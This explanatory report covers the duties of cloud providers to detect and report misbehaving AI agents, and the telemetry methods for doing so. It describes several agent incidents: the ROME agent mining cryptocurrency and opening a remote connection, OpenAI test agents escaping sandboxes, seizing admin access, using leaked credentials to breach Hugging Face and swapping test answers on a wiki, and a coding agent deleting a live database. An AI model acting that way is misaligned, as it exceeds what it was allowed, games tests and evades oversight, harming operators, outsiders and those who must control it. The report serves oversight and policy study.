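# Obligations of cloud compute providers to detect and report misbehaving AI agents

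## Who builds, runs and hosts an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a mailbox, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The software that carries out those steps runs on a computer, which the people who use agents usually rent. Compute providers are the companies that rent out computing power, from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud to small hosts of graphics chips. Their tenants are the customers whose software runs on their machines.

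A compute provider can cut off a harmful agent by switching off the machine it runs on, but the provider often knows little about what the machine is doing. Whether providers should have to find out, report it and intervene became a pressing question in 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and its head, Clément Delangue, then asked for a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. It was legally unclear who was liable, as Stan noted in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026).

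### One agent and the companies around it

The owner of an online bicycle parts shop might want an agent to visit competitors' websites every night, compare prices and update the shop's catalogue.

A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model that an agent uses. To determine each step, the agent's software sends text, called a prompt, to a model service and receives an answer. The developer may run that service itself or license a cloud company to run it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, almost all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

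A shop that uses an AI agent is the agent's operator. It starts the agent and gives it a goal and passwords. Often an intermediary sells the operator a partly built agent. HubSpot, which makes business software, offers a tool for building agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, while the customers cannot inspect the model. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company serving an AI system to users can generally see all of the system's output, whereas a website that the agent visits sees only the requests it receives.

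The compute provider supplies the machine on which the agent opens web pages and writes files, and network companies carry the traffic from that machine to the outside world. Suppose a shop's agent sends so many requests to a competitor's website that the site goes down. The competitor's technician checks the server's records and finds an internet address belonging to the compute provider. The records may not identify the shop, or even show that an AI model was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven had published stable identifiers and address ranges by which a website could recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could confirm where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection,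 and in those cases the trail may lead to a household's internet company instead of the compute provider.

If the agent runs in a data centre, though, the complaint will tend to go first to the compute provider, which knows much less about the agent than the shop or the model service does.

### What different hosts can see

How much a compute provider can see of an agent depends on what the tenant has rented. The most basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the tenant rents servers, storage and networks and installs its own software. The provider knows who pays, how large the machine is and how much traffic leaves it. If the agent calls a model service elsewhere, the prompts are normally encrypted when they cross the provider's network. A tenant can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on rented graphics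 chips. No model service is then involved, so the compute provider may be the only company besides the tenant able to stop the agent.

Some newer hosts rent out code sandboxes, which are isolated machines that exist for minutes or hours. E2B, which markets itself as a cloud for AI agents, gives each agent session its own small Linux machine, and the customer supplies the model and the prompts. Its entry plan allows 20 machines at once for up to an hour each, and a plan at $150 a month plus usage allows 100 for up to 24 hours each. Modal's *Sandboxes* gives a default lifetime of five minutes and a maximum of 24 hours, although a tenant can save the files and continue in a new sandbox. When the bicycle shop's competitor complains in the morning, the machine that did the damage may no longer exist, and the host can then answer only from the records it kept.

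The largest clouds also serve models, and when they do, they may hold the prompts. Google Cloud runs automated filters over the use of its own models. If the filters flag something suspicious, it may store the prompts for up to 90 days and let staff read them. For outside models that it labels "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, its model service, for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that its filters flag. Both companies exempt some customers.

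One company can therefore hold a month of one tenant's prompts and know almost nothing about another tenant who only rents a server. A legal duty that treated all cloud services alike would be too strict for plain servers and perhaps too lenient for model services. Even prompts do not establish a tenant's purpose. AWS concedes that the safety mechanisms around its hosted models cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate business need, and gives the example of police analysts who have to read threatening messages.

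### What the contracts already provide

Cloud companies share responsibility for security with their tenants. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software layer that splits one physical computer among several tenants. A tenant who rents a server looks after the operating system, the applications and the firewall settings. The division depends on the product. According to GÉANT, the European research-network organisation, provider and customer share responsibility for the application layer on platform services, where the provider also manages the operating system. Our shop's agent runs on a plain rented server, so it falls entirely on the tenant's side, and AWS expects customers to handle incidents on their side themselves.

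All this is about protecting the tenant's own systems and does not help the competitor whose website went down. For outsiders, the relevant document is the acceptable-use policy, which every tenant accepts. AWS (2021) forbids tenants from engaging in, or letting others engage in, illegal activity or any use that violates the security, integrity or availability of any network or computer. The wording is broad enough to cover a crashed website, whether a person or an agent crashed it. Google Cloud explicitly states that its policy applies to AI agents, and a breach can lead to suspension or termination.

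Providers have already banned most of what a misbehaving agent might do, but they have not committed to enforcing the ban. AWS says it "may" investigate a suspected violation and "may" disable access, so it can act against its tenant but has not promised the competitor that it will.

### Whom to contact

An agent misbehaves when its actions harm outsiders or break the law. Four different situations could have led the shop's agent to flood the competitor's website, and the compute provider should contact different people in each.

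The owner may have wanted the site down. Agents make this easier because, as Chan and colleagues observe, they can supply expertise that the user lacks. Warning a malicious operator gives them time to delete evidence and move to another host. It is better for the provider to preserve its records, go to the police, and alert the model service if it can identify one.

In other cases, the owner wanted only a price list, and the agent departed from its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a login problem while working in a test environment. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage volume holding the live database. The operator itself was the victim, but the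 case shows the host's difficulty, because the command came with a working token, just as a genuine order from the customer would have. When an agent departs from its instructions, the operator is the right party for the host to contact, since it wants the agent stopped and can usually stop it. It may not always be able to, as Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and none for four that act autonomously.

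An attacker may also have hijacked the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents they examined had documented weaknesses to prompt injection. If the agent was hijacked, the operator is also a victim and needs to know. AWS emails questions about suspected abuse on Bedrock to the address on the account, but an agent with access to that mailbox might read them first. A telephone call to a named person is safer. The company that sells the agent should also know, because the same planted text may work on its other customers' agents.

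Finally, there may be nobody to contact. The owner may have closed the shop and left the agent running on a prepaid account, or opened the account under a false name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews proposals that would make this rarer by tying each agent to an identifiable user or deployer, for example through credentials built on the existing login standards OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. It also mentions a sandbox that freezes the agent if its supervisor disconnects. Without such measures, the decision to stop the agent falls to the compute provider and the model service, if there is one. Stopping one machine may not be enough, because agents can start other agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when one had done so.

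When the first complaint arrives, the provider cannot tell which of these four cases it is dealing with, because a flood of requests looks the same in all of them. This argues for saving the records at once and then trying to reach a person by a route the agent does not control, with a short deadline for a reply, since these steps do some good in every case. AWS already allows itself to cut off a Bedrock customer who does not reply.

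### Five possible duties

Legislators who want more than voluntary effort could impose any of five duties, listed here from least to most intrusive into the tenant's business.

1. Answer complaints. The provider receives reports from outsiders, investigates and replies. AWS already takes such reports and tells the complainant when it has finished, though it does not share the details of its investigation.
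2. Check customers. The provider establishes who is renting, and perhaps for what purpose, before or during the service. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check.
3. Monitor. The provider looks for signs of harmful activity without waiting for a complaint.
4. Report. The provider passes what it has found to an authority, or to other companies that could act on it.
5. Suspend. The provider stops the agent, the machine or the whole account.

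A provider can carry out some of these duties without the others. It can suspend a customer in response to a complaint without monitoring anyone, and it can know a customer's name and address without knowing what the customer's software does.

### Regulatory helper or neutral landlord

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for putting legal obligations on compute providers. They propose four roles. As securers, providers would protect AI models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would retain high-level information on who used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers' computing work matched what they had declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules. Reporting to government is separate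 from these roles, and none is specifically for handling complaints from outsiders. Airlines already do similar things when they keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding, and banks do much the same with money.

The argument rests on the physical nature of computing hardware. A regulator can detect large clusters of chips, measure their use and exclude people from them, and a few companies own most of them. The argument works best for training the most advanced models, which is the activity Heim and colleagues mainly had in mind. That training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a provider can ignore nearly all its customers and look closely at a handful. An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere needs only one small machine. A provider therefore can't use size to identify the customers worth checking, and the scheme loses the feature that kept its burden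 on privacy and business low.

Heim and colleagues give the shutdown of a "computer worm-like AI system" as an example of enforcement by a compute provider, and they suggest that future thresholds could take account of a system's internet access and its ability to act with little supervision. They rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible. They consider it impossible to single out one dangerous model among a customer's workloads without seeing the customer's code or data, although confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable even to the host during processing, might eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work. A provider can therefore stop an agent by closing the customer's account, which also stops the customer's other workloads, but it has much less information for verifying what the agent is doing.

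Later authors have tried to close the gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the same identity checks and record keeping could in principle cover the everyday running of models, but warns that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that deployed agents should need a signed licence to receive computing power. The scheme is meant for agents whose effects are reversible and fall on an identifiable community, so it offers little against an operator who is hiding.

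The opposing view is that infrastructure should be neutral, so a host should supply machines to everyone on the same terms and leave wrongdoing to the police and the courts. Heim and colleagues recount that Microsoft proposed something similar in 2017, when it urged large technology companies to become a "Digital Switzerland" that would take no government's side in a cyberattack. That proposal concerned conflicts between states, but its reasoning also applies to cloud customers, who will hesitate to put confidential work on the machines of a company that watches them for somebody else. Brinsa takes a compatible position, arguing that responsibility belongs with the people who designed an agent's instructions and granted its authority. A practical objection is that capable open-weight models can run in many places outside the big clouds, so duties on those clouds will catch less misbehavior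 than their supporters hope.

Providers already depart from strict neutrality. Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian government networks in 2022, AWS scans images sent to Bedrock for child sexual abuse material and may report what it finds, and every acceptable-use policy limits whom a provider will serve. The argument for neutrality is much stronger as an objection to monitoring every customer, and Heim and colleagues partly accept it, calling direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. The argument is weakest when a criminal, or an operator who has disappeared, has left an open-weight model running on a rented server, because the host may be the only party able to switch it off.

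## What the hosts saw in two incidents of 2025 and 2026

Companies have published enough about two incidents to show who held evidence of a misbehaving agent and what they did with it. At Alibaba, the first warning came from the host's firewall. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, no host is publicly known to have warned anyone. In both incidents, the agents belonged to AI developers that had security staff and wanted the behaviour to stop, unlike a criminal or an operator who has vanished.

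### The firewall alarm at Alibaba Cloud

Research teams at the Chinese technology group Alibaba built the coding agent ROME on one of the group's own models, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The teams trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted many tasks on Alibaba Cloud servers by running commands and programs, and the training strengthened whatever behaviour scored well.

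*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the developers met urgently early one morning after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters and records a tenant's network traffic, flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts were severe and of several kinds, including some for attempts to reach machines on the internal network and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

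The developers took this for an ordinary security incident, either misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider. That was a sensible guess, since an intruder using the servers to mine cryptocurrency would have set off much the same alerts. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using its tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME itself had started those steps. Although none of its tasks required it, ROME had used graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened a connection to an outside address through which someone could have controlled the machine remotely.

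Finding the cause required both the firewall records and the tenant's logs. The firewall records showed when the traffic left and from which servers, but only the tenant's logs could show that an agent had caused it. The developers had no reason to search those logs until the alarm came.

The host and tenant belonged to the same group, so the case is weak evidence of how unrelated companies would behave. An alert from a sister company is easy to trust and discuss. A managed firewall also serves the tenant, and warning tenants about problems on their own servers raises few of the objections that a host would face for monitoring customers to protect outsiders. The developers do not say when the first alarm came, how long they took to identify the agent, or whether Alibaba Cloud told anyone else. According to The Block, the paper was first published in December 2025, so outsiders learned of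 the incident after an unknown delay.

### From OpenAI's first alert to its disclosure

OpenAI has published a technical report on the intrusion into Hugging Face, with times to the minute. The company was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could fetch software only through an internal package store, Artifactory.

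Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, as 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, might have them.

OpenAI's timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, runs as follows.

- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerts staff that something is scanning the internal research network. They trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop.
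- 5 July: The package store has crashed under the agents' traffic. Staff discover that somebody has taken administrator control of it, take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials. The next day they tell its maker, JFrog, about the weakness. Hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents reach the public internet.
- 9 July: Agents run code inside an application that belongs to a tenant of Modal, the sandbox host. That evening they start to keep data and tools in a customer's account at a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The login details had leaked online earlier.
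- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Less than 13 hours after first running code there, they have administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether its own data is safe.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research environment. About five and a half hours later, staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
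- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the two cases on 20 July almost by accident. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had used them. It added that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. The evidence linking the two cases had been in an account at a third company, which is not reported to have noticed anything.

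Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion within about two and a half days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, which detected the compromise by connecting several of them. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, and nobody raised their priority or put them together while the agents were at work. The worst of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

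When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible or what model they used. According to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026), the FBI had the report before OpenAI made contact on 20 July.

These accounts come from the company whose agents caused the harm and from the company that suffered it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an outside investigation carried out on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, but it covers the agents' behaviour, not the hosts' records.

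### What Modal has said

The public learned of Modal's part on 28 July. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Reuters that the agent had exploited code a customer was running on Modal's machines. In Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal blames the customer, who had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

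Modal repeats this in a short statement. The application was built to compile and run whatever code strangers submitted, and it required no login. The agent's code stayed inside that customer's container, the isolated environment where the application ran, and affected no other customer. Modal adds that sandboxes are never open to the public by default and that customers have controls to keep them closed. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its report.

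The customer's identity remains unknown. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* cites a source who linked the application to CyberGym, an earlier hacking test by the university researchers behind ExploitGym. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that one of those researchers, Jingxuan He, told Bloomberg he did not know who had set up the application. Hugging Face later corrected its timeline to attribute the application to an unknown third party who had labelled it CyberGym, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Modal presumably knows whose account it was, but declined to comment to Axios on the CyberGym connection.

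Modal has not said whether it noticed the agent, who told it about the intrusion, when it contacted the customer, or who closed the application. Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from the sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes passages from Hugging Face's timeline, which do not mention any help from Modal. Accounts also differ on when the abuse began. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face says the agent was running commands with full control of the sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and full control to 11:34. Modal's records might resolve the discrepancy.

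Modal could probably have seen signs of the agents' activity. According to OpenAI, the agents used the customer's container to query other companies' services, forward requests through short-lived tunnels and publish results on Hugging Face. On 12 July they connected it to Hugging Face's private company network. All of this creates outgoing traffic. But the application existed to run strangers' code, so unfamiliar programs making unfamiliar connections may have been normal for it. Modal's silence is consistent with having seen nothing, or with having noticed, acted and kept quiet to protect a customer.

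Other hosts have said even less. OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that its models had entered four accounts at four outside services. Nolan reports that the agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only looked at the remaining two. Claims Journal notes that they also used public paste sites, screenshot services and similar web tools. On the day of the update, 15 days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly, which suggests that it had not yet told all of them.

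Part of OpenAI's research environment also ran on a public cloud. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of a cluster there and opened entry points to it from the internet. OpenAI attributes that day's alert to its own monitoring tool. Its report mentions no warning from a cloud company on that day or earlier.

The table shows what each company had and did. "Probably" marks records that a company in that position would normally hold but has not described.

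| Company | Evidence it held | Known to have noticed? | Whom it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Firewall records for ROME's servers | Yes, on an unpublished date | ROME's developers, on an unpublished date |
| ROME's developers | Training logs and the agent's tool use | Yes, after the firewall alarm | The public, in December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, the agents' logs and their messages to one another | Yes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | JFrog on 6 July, about the software weakness; Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July |
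| OpenAI's cloud host | Probably account actions and traffic volumes | Not published | Not published |
| Modal | Probably the customer's identity, usage and outgoing traffic | Not published | The press, on 28 July |
| Modal's customer | Probably the application's logs | Not published | Not published |
| Organization 1 | Probably logins and uploads on one customer's account | Not published | Not published |
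| Hugging Face | Security alerts and platform logs, later some of the agent's logs | Yes, by 13 July | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July |

### Would a legal duty have helped?

Customer identity checks would have changed almost nothing in either incident. Alibaba Cloud knew exactly who was training ROME. In July, the agents used an application that a real Modal customer had left open, rather than opening their own account, and they entered Organization 1 with a real customer's login. Verifying both customers' identities would not have revealed the agents, and would have helped only afterwards, by giving the host someone to contact.

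The case for monitoring is stronger, because monitoring exposed ROME. In the July case it also had time to work. About 44 hours passed between the agents' first code on Modal's machines, according to OpenAI's timeline, and the first leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems. If Modal had shut down the application on the first day, the agents would have lost their base before the intrusion began, but they might well have found another. By 10 July they had 14 working Hugging Face credentials that did not depend on Modal, and they could already send requests to the internet through OpenAI's package store. A shutdown would more likely have delayed the agents than stopped them. Even that assumes Modal could have distinguished hostile code from the strangers' code that ran in the application every day, which would be hard to do from traffic records.

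The two companies might have achieved more, at lower cost, by searching public material for their customers' credentials and cancelling any they found. They could have done this without examining anybody's private work. The Organization 1 login came from a public archive of leaked text, and the 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Cancelling them would have taken away the Organization 1 account and the 14 credentials, but it would not have stopped agents that were also finding new weaknesses in software.

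Better complaint handling could have shortened the week after the intrusion, when the agents were still running and nobody knew whose they were. It could not have shortened the intrusion itself, because Hugging Face cut the agents off on the first day it is known to have acted. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies between them may already have had the evidence that linked the cases three days later, though Hugging Face has not said when it first came across the OpenAI server name. If a complaint about that server had reached OpenAI's security team by 17 July, the company might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when the agents took over a cluster in OpenAI's own environment.

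A duty to report might have helped earlier. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training exercise used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create repositories there, and they set up a small relay on Hugging Face's machines to reach the rest of the web. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had internet access it should not have had. At best, a prompt message to Hugging Face could have given it more than six weeks to cancel leaked credentials and look for similar activity. But OpenAI does not say that the team knew Hugging Face was involved, and it has found no evidence linking the May activity to the July intrusion. Whether any law would have required a report at that stage depends on its reporting threshold.

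OpenAI, which ran the agents, had the best opportunity to catch them because it had much better evidence than the hosts and had it sooner. On 27 June, 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July, its responders knew that test agents were scanning the internal network and leaving one another messages in the package store, and they let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also believes that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. A host that rents out plain servers never sees that reasoning, though duties on hosts could have added a second chance to catch these agents.

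### Incidents that outsiders found

Complaint handling would have had its best chance in the DseWiki case, which hardly anyone noticed at the time. On 24 May 2026, AI agents began using the site, a German wiki for programmers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, to swap answers to a timed test. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits within a week, creating backup copies of pages once they saw that the moderator was deleting them. The activity stopped on 22 June.

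About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. So on 2 June someone had seen the edits, the host was large and had staff to answer complaints, and it could probably have reached its tenant the same day. A complaint followed up within a week would have prevented most of the edits. There is no public record that anybody complained, probably because the edits looked like ordinary spam on a nearly dead website rather than a sign that an AI developer had lost control of its agents, and because deleting a page takes less effort than tracing an internet address and writing to Microsoft.

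Reuters reported that the episode came to light only in late August, when independent researchers searched for traces of unauthorised agents. The researchers believe that OpenAI found out in June. They write, in a passage quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), that the activity collapsed a day after the company learned of it. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI already knew that its agents were posting on an outside website when the on-call team let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. Reuters' sources put the discovery later. According to *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026), those sources said that OpenAI officials learned of the activity some weeks before it became public and withheld the information while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI replied that the two incidents were unrelated and that it had acted in good faith.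 It now says it is working on rules for when to share such incidents.

Since then, volunteers have kept finding sites where agents gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They can read what the agents wrote, but Fortune describes the agents only as "seemingly" OpenAI's. A cloud company could identify the paying customer behind any traffic that left its own machines from the internet address and time.

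On 11 May, the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious new packages on RubyGems, the public library from which Ruby programmers download packages. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* reports that thousands of accounts had uploaded tens of thousands more within a day. Mend attributes the accounts to attackers, and it is not clear that AI agents played any part. RubyGems stopped new registrations and removed the malicious packages, neither of which required knowing whether agents were involved. Existing users could still publish throughout, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*.

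## What a compute provider can detect

Microsoft could probably have traced the DseWiki edits to a paying customer, but only after somebody told it where to look. To notice a misbehaving agent without a complaint, a compute provider has to rely on telemetry, the records its systems produce as they run. Providers already keep many of these records to send bills, repair faults and catch fraud. The records show fairly well how much computing a tenant does and where its traffic goes, but they contain very little evidence of the tenant's purpose.

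### Bills and account logs

Every provider records which machines a tenant rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider this billing data very difficult or impossible for a tenant to alter, whereas a tenant can often fake the name and address on the account. Billing data is useful for detecting large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The bicycle shop's agent needs only one small server, and the bill would be much the same whether the agent was comparing prices or attacking a competitor.

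A bill can still reveal an agent's runaway spending. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an AWS account in May 2026 and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five servers with 48 processors each, then repeated the order several times. People who discussed the case thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to the card. In another case, attackers stole the access keys of a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and ran up $14,000 in charges for Claude models in a day.

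Both tenants learned what had happened from the card charge, not from AWS. A provider could easily search for bills that jump a thousandfold, but the search would also flag customers who had just launched a product or started a big job. Any jump would show up late, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours.

Logs of account actions are faster. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records within minutes that somebody has started a server or called a model. It shows which credential they used, but not whether a person, a script or an agent was using it, which was the difficulty in the PocketOS case. It also doesn't record most of what an agent does once its server is running, such as opening web pages and executing programs. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, advises tenants to set alerts for the launch of large servers. That makes sense for tenants because they know what they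 meant to rent, while AWS would have to guess.

### Network traffic

A compute provider carries its tenants' traffic, so it can record the addresses involved and the size, timing and direction of each packet of data, even when encryption hides the content. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the way a program opens an encrypted connection can also identify the software library it uses.

An agent that relies on a hosted model has to contact the model service at every step. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, reports that one of them, a cybersecurity director, called watching traffic to model services the most reliable method available today. But this traffic shows only that a tenant uses a model, which is normal. Bollinger and colleagues concede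 that developers now generate so much of it that volume alone is not a reliable sign. If the model runs on the same rented machine as the agent, there is no such traffic to see.

Traffic to other destinations reveals more about harm. A flood of requests to one website or a scan of thousands of addresses stands out, whether a person or an agent sends it. Slower abuse is hard to notice. The agents on DseWiki, for example, averaged fewer than 80 edits an hour even in their busiest week, which is very little traffic for a cloud server.

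Firewalls check this traffic for suspicious patterns, which is how Alibaba Cloud came to warn ROME's developers. Some of this data already exists, because providers run firewalls to protect their own infrastructure and offer tenants further security products, many of them free. Firewalls work best when an attack resembles earlier ones. An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of attempts to detect anything unusual had "never really succeeded", and that patterns written by people who knew the threats had worked better. *Research on Enhancing Cloud Computing Network Security using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2025) describes a cloud detector with 97.3% accuracy that at first raised false alarms over batch jobs, traffic spikes and large numbers of automated requests, all of which honest agents also produce. Corrections from analysts later removed 85% of the false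 alarms.

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about AI agents. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, including 416 in which the agent attacked a practice website, wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. They tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on 209 of the runs, 20 of them malicious. The methods could use the size, timing and direction of packets, but not the addresses.

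All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 90%. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. Results depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the website attacks, which involve distinctive scanning. The same four caught none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to leave its sandbox, because that traffic looks like ordinary programming.

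A host might do better by using the addresses the researchers hid. But it would face a harder problem, because the detectors were trained on other runs of the same 20 tasks, and real tenants run a much wider range of tasks.

Other tests produced higher scores on easier questions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs by teams of agents. They used packet sizes, timing and direction to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy, the type of prompt with 76.7% and the team's task with up to 90.7%. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, an earlier system that identifies which agent produced a stretch of traffic. AgentPrint scored 0.866, where 1 means it found every case and made no mistakes.

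In the tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the detector chose from a short list of known answers, and the researchers had already split the traffic into separate runs. A rented server mixes traffic from many programs, and its actual task may not be on any list. The answers are also too broad to identify misbehaviour. For example, one of the ten team tasks was database work, which covers both repairing the operator's own database and deleting the contents of someone else's.

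### Power draw

A chip's pattern of power use depends on what it is computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for recognising training by its power use, but researchers have since published several results.

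*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects AI training from nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The software recognised 98.9% of ordinary training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised runs.

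*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that five-second recordings from a probe clamped around a single chip's power cables were enough to distinguish training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a provider would get nearly three false alarms a day from each chip, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate.

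For most agents, these methods can't detect misbehavior. An agent that calls a hosted model can run on an ordinary server without any AI chips. If a tenant rents chips to run the agent's model, the power readings show only that a model is running, as they would for a customer-service chatbot. The readings would be more useful against an agent that diverts chips to another purpose. Rahman and Tajdari's software can distinguish training from cryptocurrency mining, so similar readings might have exposed ROME.

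Providers already meter the power use of their clusters to keep them working properly, and some collect detailed readings from individual chips, according to Heim and colleagues. A tenant can partly disguise its work, but this usually slows the work down. Readings from a probe clamped to the cables are harder to fake, but every chip needs its own probe.

### Prompts and the inside of the machine

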